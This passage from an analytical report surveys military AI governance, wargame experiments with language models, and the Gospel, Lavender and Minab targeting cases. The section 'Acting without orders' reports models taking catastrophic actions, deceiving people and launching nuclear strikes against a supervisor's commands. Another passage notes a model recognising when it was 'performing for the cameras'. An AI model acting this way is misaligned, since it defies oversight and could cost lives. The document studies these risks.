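News of a fault found by one buyer might not reach the other either. Suppose a patient dies and the hospital discovers that the model makes more mistakes when a doctor's notes are badly translated. The Act's rules on serious incidents would require a report to a regulator, but they wouldn't require anyone to warn the ministry, whose tool reads translated phone calls.

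### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

If the Pentagon were the buyer, it would have to follow its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive sets policy for "autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops use them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including a ship's close-in gun if a person supervises it.

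The headquarters tool wouldn't need this senior review, because a commander approves each strike. If the army connected the same software to a drone that attacked every vehicle the software recommended, the drone would need the review, even though the error rate hadn't changed. The directive also doesn't cover cyber weapons, including the self-copying kind that Dubber and Lazar worry about.

Both supporters and critics of military AI want changes to the directive. At a hearing in May 2026, Joni Ernst, who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She said the directive was not designed for the pace at which the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, agreed that it "absolutely needs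 updating", citing possible threats and lessons from the war in Iran. Tan (2026) also calls for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### International rules for military AI

The United States has also promoted a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed since 2023. It covers military AI generally, so it would apply to the targeting tool. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, reduce unintended bias and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These ideas are familiar to safety and ethics researchers, but the declaration isn't binding. An early draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version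 omits this commitment.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, China declined to endorse a more detailed document. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want those limits to put them behind their adversaries.

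The UN talks on autonomous weapons could eventually produce binding rules, but on a narrower subject. The 1980 convention already restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the November 2026 conference, government experts had agreed on elements of a text about autonomous weapons but not on its legal status, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed negotiating a binding agreement.

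Their proposal failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits and dragged out the talks. The talks produced the two-year mandate to draw up an instrument, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

A month earlier, 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a minority can't block a resolution, had called for negotiations. Many of the same governments take part in both bodies, so the voting rules explain much of the difference in results. Supporters of a treaty could write their own outside the convention, as campaigners and friendly governments did with landmines in 1997. They would then have to decide whether a treaty without the United States and Russia was better than a weaker one with them.

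The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict others, Anews reports. Safety researchers study unpredictability, and diplomats would need their help to decide how unpredictable a weapon must be to fall under the first ban. Neither ban would cover a tool that only recommends targets.

### Washington's push for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is the clearest example of an institution rewarding speed. The Secretary of War asked for monthly progress reports and wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also gave officials 180 days to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, a demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

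The Secretary's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" depends on how much harm being overtaken would do, as in the example of the two rival states. The claim may be right for some uses, such as software that finds incoming drones during an attack, and wrong for others, such as advice on whether to retaliate against a nuclear power. The Secretary doesn't distinguish between these uses, and the strategy includes no estimate of either risk.

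In April the military revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the guidance foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans currently initiate them. The guidance acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but provides none. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

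On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its accompanying guidance. It directed agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives, which is close to what safety researchers mean by alignment. Agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for review.

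Many safety researchers would worry about its requirement that agencies ensure no company can disable an AI system the military relies on. From an officer's point of view, this prevents a supplier from switching off a tool in the middle of a battle. But if a developer discovered that its model was sabotaging code, the same rule could delay or prevent a shutdown.

The memorandum bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to the existing legal ban. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. As is normal for such documents, the memorandum creates no rights that can be enforced in court, so it gives people under surveillance no new remedy.

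Analysts disagree about the overall direction of policy. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to adoption. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as more cautious than the administration's earlier approach to AI companies. The memorandum is less dismissive of alignment than the January strategy, but most of its instructions are meant to speed up AI adoption.

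The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it isn't clear whether it met the deadline. Officials also had to write a policy for AI in national security systems that is as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, but only "to the extent appropriate", which lets them decide how much of the gap between the two sets of rules to close.

### Congress and its limits

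In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former intelligence analyst, introduced a bill to ban the military from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, or to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation. Her *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) says that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". This is similar to Nozick's idea of rights as limits that no benefit can override. But the Secretary of Defense could waive the limit on autonomous killing for a short time, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to their legislators.

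The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Newswav's *One of the lawmakers in illegal orders video introduces bill*. If that is true, the bill would prohibit little that the Pentagon now wants to do, but as law it would bind later defense secretaries who might want to change the policy.

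Slotkin's bill was still in committee at the end of August. Legislators had a better chance of passing limits as part of the annual defence authorisation act. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the agreement of its Republican majority, approved limits based mostly on a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the main provisions would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selects targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses.

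Like IST's respondents, the committee was firmest about nuclear launches. Its text absolutely bans letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. For other weapons, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase already in Directive 3000.09, and adds details about what this means. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democrats' bills.

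The text gives the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking that these systems work against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Even if every official there agreed with safety researchers, the office would have to do far more testing with far less money.

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents. The version that came out of committee in June combined that programme with a plan to deploy AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

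An attempt to start debate in the Senate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46. The Democratic leader objected to military action against Iran and to the size of the budget, so the delay had little to do with AI. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating a final version in late November. Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

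A Pentagon memo of 3 December set out plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the defence bill is doubtful.

### Should armed forces have their own rules?

One argument for separate rules is that civilian AI law is written for products that shouldn't hurt anyone. A triage tool is defective if it kills patients, but armies use targeting tools to kill people. A product regulator couldn't judge whether a targeting tool works properly without deciding whom the army may attack, which the law of war already covers. The AI Act's preamble makes much the same argument.

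Secrecy also matters, because a public report that a tool fails to recognise repainted trucks would show an enemy how to evade it. Governments rarely allow foreign inspectors into their military headquarters. If the Council of Europe had tried to include defence in its convention, some states might have refused to join, leaving their citizens with less protection from civilian AI.

But the exemptions extend well beyond the battlefield. An intelligence service that uses AI to search its own citizens' messages can claim a national security exemption, although the law of war doesn't protect those citizens in peacetime. Human rights law still applies, but it lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on testing and records. Even in war, the duty to take precautions doesn't specify how many vehicles a tool may mislabel, or who must retest it after an update. Secrecy is also a better reason to use inspectors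 with security clearances than to have no outside inspectors. Several countries already have parliamentary committees that examine secret programmes.

The case for separation is strongest for decisions about whom to attack and weakest for faults in a model that military and civilian customers share. Governments could keep separate rules for targeting but require a developer that finds a dangerous fault to warn all its customers, including the defence ministry. The ministry could report faults to the developer in confidence. Even then, a report might reveal what the ministry uses the model for, so officials would want to remove the details. The developer might then be unable to reproduce the fault and fix it.

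## Experiments with simulated crises

A model's faults could matter most when a government asks it for advice in a crisis. Researchers can't safely test what a model would recommend in a real crisis, so they use wargames, which armed forces have long used to rehearse decisions. In these experiments, language models play some or all of the roles. Security specialists know how to write plausible crisis scenarios, and safety researchers are used to running a model many times to see how its behaviour varies.

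### Eight countries played by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues invented eight countries for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) and had the same model play all of them. The team included AI researchers and a wargaming specialist from the Hoover Institution, and published the paper at the ethics conference FAccT.

Each game lasted 14 turns. On every turn the model wrote its private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences. The team tested five models, playing ten games with each in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

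All five models escalated early, even without provocation, and built up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks were rare in four of them. Over ten games each with no opening incident, GPT-3.5 launched about 12 in total and Llama 2 about 4, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, launched about 20 per game and once gave as its reason "We have it! Let's use it."

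Those models are long out of date. The neutral scenario wasn't entirely neutral, because some countries' descriptions said they aimed to change the world order. One model played every country, so the games can't show how it would behave towards a calmer opponent. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept.

### How an average can hide a nuclear attack

To compare the models, the team calculated an escalation score for each country. They sorted actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a weight of 2ˣ − 4, so each step up adds more to the weight than the last. They then summed the weights of the country's actions.

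In the invented example below, two models each play 50 games and take ten actions per game. Model A behaves the same way in 49 games and launches a nuclear attack in the other.

| Type of action | Weight | Model A, 49 games | Model A, 1 game | Model B, all 50 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Status quo | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Posturing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
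| Violent escalation | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear attack | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score per game** | | **−8** | **52** | **6** |

Model A's average is (49 × −8 + 52) ÷ 50 = −6.8, and model B's is 6. By this measure, model A is the more peaceful of the two, even though it starts a nuclear war. Model A would have the higher average only if the weight for a nuclear attack were above 700 instead of 60.

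Something similar happened in the real experiment. In the games without an opening incident, Llama 2 had the lowest average score of any model, 4.44, although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored 9.78, partly because it took about three times as many actions and the score adds actions up. Rivera and colleagues reported the rare attacks separately, but an official who saw only a ranking would be misled.

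Testers who run only a few games can also miss the problem. Ten games with Model A have an 82 per cent chance of including no nuclear attack (0.98¹⁰), and testers would need about 150 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

A safety researcher would probably reject model A, because one nuclear war in 50 crises is far too many. A defence planner might treat the model's moves in those 50 games as advice that staff would check. If the staff stopped nine out of ten bad recommendations, the rate would fall to one war in 500 crises. The planner might even consider model B more dangerous, since it puts pressure on the rival in every game and the rival might respond. The safety researcher could fairly ask what evidence supports the nine-in-ten figure, since games between models cannot measure how often people would stop a bad recommendation.

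### Experts and models in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human players, which Rivera's team had not done. The 214 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia. They formed 48 teams and advised an American president on a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats confronted an aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game separately, with each model simulating a whole team.

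The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams they could easily have missed a moderate one. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets.

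Some of the models' worst failures were in imitating a team. Their simulated advisers hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A headquarters that used such a model to rehearse a staff debate would learn very little about how real people argue.

The president's instructions put American lives first, the ships second and avoiding escalation third. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the researchers included these priorities in the briefing than when they left them out. An instruction to avoid escalation may not produce restraint if it ranks below other goals.

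The researchers told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither factor made a significant difference to the experts' choices, though the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. This finding apparently conflicts with a common assumption among safety researchers that a commander who sees a bad test result will rely less on the system.

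### Acting without orders

Other experiments test whether a model will take drastic steps that nobody asked it to take. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that the goals of being helpful, harmless and honest can conflict. For instance, a model that puts its mission first might do great harm to complete it and then lie about what it had done.

Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models and found that the models could take catastrophic actions and deceive people without being told to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. According to a summary in *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), more capable models were not necessarily safer, since stronger reasoning often increased the risks.

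Xu's team built the simulations to bring this behaviour out, so we can't tell from them how often it would happen in real use. But even planners unimpressed by escalation scores should take this result seriously, because armed forces depend on subordinates who follow lawful orders. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, cite both Rivera's and Xu's experiments in arguing that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research.

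### A game that rewards escalation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London, who writes about strategy, set newer models against one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

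In 95 per cent of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after nuclear threats and attacks. Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons didn't hold the models back.

The rules make this less surprising. Whichever side escalates further on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead wins the game. Nuclear weapons damage both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't affect who wins. One leader's profile describes him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warn that the opportunity "may not come again". Claude's explanation of why it had to press its advantage included that phrase. A human player who wanted to win might well have escalated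 too, but Payne's experiment had no human players, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used them and lost all four of its contests with other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A test without deadlines would have made it look safe. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't completely separate the two effects.

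Payne calls GPT-5.2's behaviour without a deadline "pathologically passive". In one such scenario, it played against itself for 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon, while one side slowly lost territory. A safety researcher might consider that the best result of the tournament, but a strategist would see a state that rivals can bully and may be tempted to attack. The two could read the same transcript and recommend opposite changes to the model.

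The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. At 10 per cent per action, a player who takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to accidents in his main text, although he writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose it. If the main text is right, these two cases illustrate Danzig's warning that a leader who plans to stop just short of disaster leaves no room for a mistake.

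### Asking the same question five times

With only 21 games, Payne could say little about how much a model's answers vary by chance. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that works on AI data and testing. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times.

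In the scenarios about escalation, every model, including GPT-5.2, which Payne had also tested, recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Threats to use them were much more common, appearing in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. The format probably explains much of the contrast with Payne's games, since the scenarios were single multiple-choice questions with no territory to win.

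The answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that another run might have given different advice.

Gemini 3.1 Pro resembled model A in the invented example. It advised against any escalation in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. It was the most consistent model, so its nuclear answers may have come from the same few scenarios each time. That would make the fault easier for testers to find and guard against, but also easier for an enemy to trigger. By contrast, 78 per cent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers were to questions that it answered differently in other runs.

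Safety researchers and strategists might also disagree about why models' advice differs by country. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap could be a sign of bias, or it could reflect countries' different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues say they can't call the differences bias without a neutral standard for comparison.

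The two-choice format probably made the models look less cooperative than they were. Two of them rejected arms control about 70 per cent of the time when they could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a few questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

Jensen's team tested newer models than the other experimenters did, but none of these experiments included the flagship models of late 2026. The results may not carry over to those models, given how differently GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved in Rivera's games.

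### Would an officer catch the mistake?

The defence planner in the invented example assumed that staff would stop nine out of ten bad recommendations. Experiments on automation bias have come closest to testing that assumption.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random. Giving in to wrong advice from the AI counted as automation bias, and rejecting its correct advice counted as the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion.

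Over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were of a similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often (14 against 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables, 6.5 against 11.6 per cent in its text). They were also nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was not, whereas this made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military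 education may help.

A simpler explanation for part of this is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing. People who can do the task have less reason to change their minds, whatever they think of AI. The cadets may also have been trying harder.

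The cadets' respect for testing is encouraging, but it didn't help them in this experiment, because advice from the adviser labelled "extensively tested" was no more likely to be right. In a real headquarters, that label would come from a safety case or a test report, so an officer who rightly values testing could still trust a bad system if the testers had missed something.

Training people to distrust machines could also backfire. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

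Cadets aren't serving officers, and identifying a drawing of an aircraft is much easier than judging a paragraph of plausible strategic advice. The experiments give some evidence that training and skill help, but they can't support a figure like nine out of ten for a commander in a crisis.

### What the wargames leave out

Real leaders consult lawyers, allies, intelligence staff and rival advisers rather than deciding alone after reading a page of text, and any of these people might stop a bad idea or make it worse. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in charge of nuclear use, so a model is more likely to influence leaders and their advisers than to replace them.

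A model's behaviour also depends heavily on the text it is given. In Jensen's experiment, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points, but had no significant effect on most of the other models. Jensen and colleagues also report a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that the severity of all six models' choices changed significantly between the first and second rounds, so one answer may be a poor guide to the next. A defence ministry would therefore have to test its own system with its own instructions and documents.

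The models may also treat the exercise as fiction. Rivera's team told them their actions would have real consequences, but nobody can check whether that changed anything. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that it knew when it was "performing for the cameras". A model that is continuing a story might escalate because stories about nuclear crises need drama, while one that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in use. Because the error could go in either direction, researchers can't just correct for it.

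Safety researchers working alone could easily have repeated mistakes that wargamers already knew about. Long before language models, the US military had tried replacing human players with computer models, and according to Lamparth and colleagues this led to more "rational" play but more use of nuclear weapons. Wargamers have also written for years about how an umpire's rulings can distort a game. Rivera's team used GPT-3.5 to narrate events, which made it a kind of umpire. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies wargamers' practices to AI evaluations in which another AI is the judge.

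Security specialists would have missed other problems. A traditional wargame takes many busy people a day or more, so its organisers may run it only once or twice, and a disaster that happens in one game out of 50 will probably never appear. AI testers routinely repeat a game, shuffle the order of the options and change one sentence at a time. Without these methods, staff might have played one calm game with Gemini and approved the model.

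The most important experiment, in which serving officers use a current model in a simulated crisis and have to decide whether to believe it, has not yet been done. In Lamparth's study the experts and models played separately, and in Kahn's the cadets received scripted advice instead of a real model's. Exercises for officials sometimes come closer, but the same scenario is rarely repeated often enough to measure anything.

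Universities would struggle to run that experiment alone, because it needs officers' time and, ideally, the system they use. Samotin works at West Point, where the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets to ask for volunteers and offered bonus points for taking part. Researchers without a colleague there would have found it much harder to study military personnel.

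## What systems in use have shown

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets in real wars, but nobody has measured how serving officers treat a model's advice in a crisis. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked other companies' computers. Outsiders know only part of what happened in either case, and much of what they know comes from anonymous sources or from the organisations involved.

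### Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023, less than two months into the war in Gaza, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described an Israeli system called Gospel that recommends buildings to bomb. The report drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, one of whom said staff felt they were judged by how many targets they produced.

The Israeli military has confirmed that Gospel exists, and its spokesperson said the system produces targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that staff had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas in 2021 an AI-assisted unit produced 100 a day. The military said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in its 2014 campaign. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets came from Gospel.

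A second system, Lavender, is more disputed because it rates people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely they resembled known militants, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets. After staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and judged 90 per cent to be correct, the army let officers treat its output almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. Two said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

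The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told *The Guardian* that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to check every target independently, and that commanders judge each strike separately.

No independent analyst has had access to either system, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the officers' claims. But Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. If so, the description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used the tools.

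The evidence about what the systems do is therefore stronger than the evidence about how carefully people checked the results. The IDF and the officers could both be telling the truth about the checking, since a directive only describes what analysts are supposed to do.

### How errors, haste and approval rules combine

Suppose a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations and 10 per cent are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, the army will still attack 50 people or buildings by mistake.

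Suppose commanders lower the score needed for a recommendation to get more targets. The system adds 500 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 30 per cent of them are misidentified. With more cases to check, reviewers may also catch fewer errors.

| | Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 100 | Half | 50 |
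| Lower threshold | 1,500 | 250 | Half | 125 |
| Lower threshold, rushed review | 1,500 | 250 | One fifth | 200 |

Recommendations have risen by half, but mistaken approvals have quadrupled. One of Abraham's sources described this kind of pressure, saying that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold while superiors shouted for more. One officer can review 1,000 recommendations in under six hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 500 hours at half an hour each.

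The rules for approving strikes may matter more than errors in choosing targets. If the army carries out the 950 strikes remaining in the first row and each kills an average of three bystanders, 2,850 bystanders will die, along with 50 people wrongly chosen as targets. Halving the mistaken approvals would save about 100 lives, while stricter rules that cut the average from three bystanders to two would save 950. A safety researcher who concentrates on the error rate could therefore improve the system without preventing most of the civilian deaths.

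The staff's check, which gave the reported figure of 90 per cent, tested affiliation with Hamas at the threshold they were using then, so it didn't cover a lower one. Another source said that the people who trained Lavender had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A system can match such labels perfectly and still select civilians. Taking 10 per cent of 37,000 doesn't give the number of people the army killed by mistake, because the list reached that size at a low threshold, where the error rate was probably higher, and there is no evidence that the army attacked everyone on it.

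A correct identification can still lead to a strike on the wrong house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that tracks phones and alerts operators when a target reaches a particular place, but people in a war zone lend, lose and replace their phones, so the phone's location may not be the target's.

### What each community saw in Gaza

Ethics researchers responded to the reports early. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman wrote that the investigation of Gospel stood out to people who had been following the automation of military killing. The AI Now Institute complained that "the AI safety conversation remains silent" on such systems and announced work to make them central to it. Human Rights Watch raised a legal objection that accuracy tests don't address. It argued that scoring a whole population reverses the law of war's presumption that a person is a civilian for anyone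 whose contacts look suspicious.

These critics paid less attention to how well people would have done without the system. A senior officer told Abraham that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The system may make fewer identification errors than such a soldier, but that wouldn't justify a 20-second check or the number of bystanders the army was prepared to kill.

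Military analysts knew more about where mistakes enter the targeting process. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI, follows a target from raw surveillance data to the assessment after a strike. The model will keep repeating its errors unless someone feeds the results back into it, and Sylvia found no sign that the IDF was doing this. He also points out that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan used a preset limit on civilian deaths, so the practice didn't begin with AI. He concludes that Israel used AI to speed up and expand targeting, and that human choices are to blame for failures.

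Sylvia first argued that Gospel played a limited role, but he writes that later reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. Human Rights Watch uses machine learning concepts to explain that Lavender probably learned from a group of suspected militants and a much larger population whose status was unconfirmed. The larger group supplies no reliable examples of innocent people, so the system's way of distinguishing them from militants is guesswork.

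### The school in Minab

The most closely examined case from another war is an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report on an internal Pentagon investigation, which attributes the deaths of 123 children to two Tomahawk missiles. Other counts are higher, including more than 170 dead, mostly students, in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

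The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

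American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and helps them set priorities. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Whether AI contributed to the mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites a *New York Times* report that planners may not have used the version with Claude for this strike.

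None of the published evidence shows that an AI decided to attack the school. The model may have worked exactly as intended, but with a false record. Reviewers who check the same false record that the machine used may catch none of the resulting errors, however long they spend, whereas the invented example assumed that they caught half. Thousands of trials of the system's ability to recognise vehicles wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

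Shanahan and Reiner draw a similar lesson from the military's early projects in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest". A humanitarian lawyer would add that the duty to take precautions is the same whether the fault lies in a model or a database. The Asser Institute's lawyers think that duty was obviously breached. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

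Minab is also evidence that an institution can fail to use what its own people know, since the analyst had seen the changes. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to check targets, and that cuts had reduced the staff who work on protecting civilians. Better-informed officers might still have made the same mistake under those conditions.

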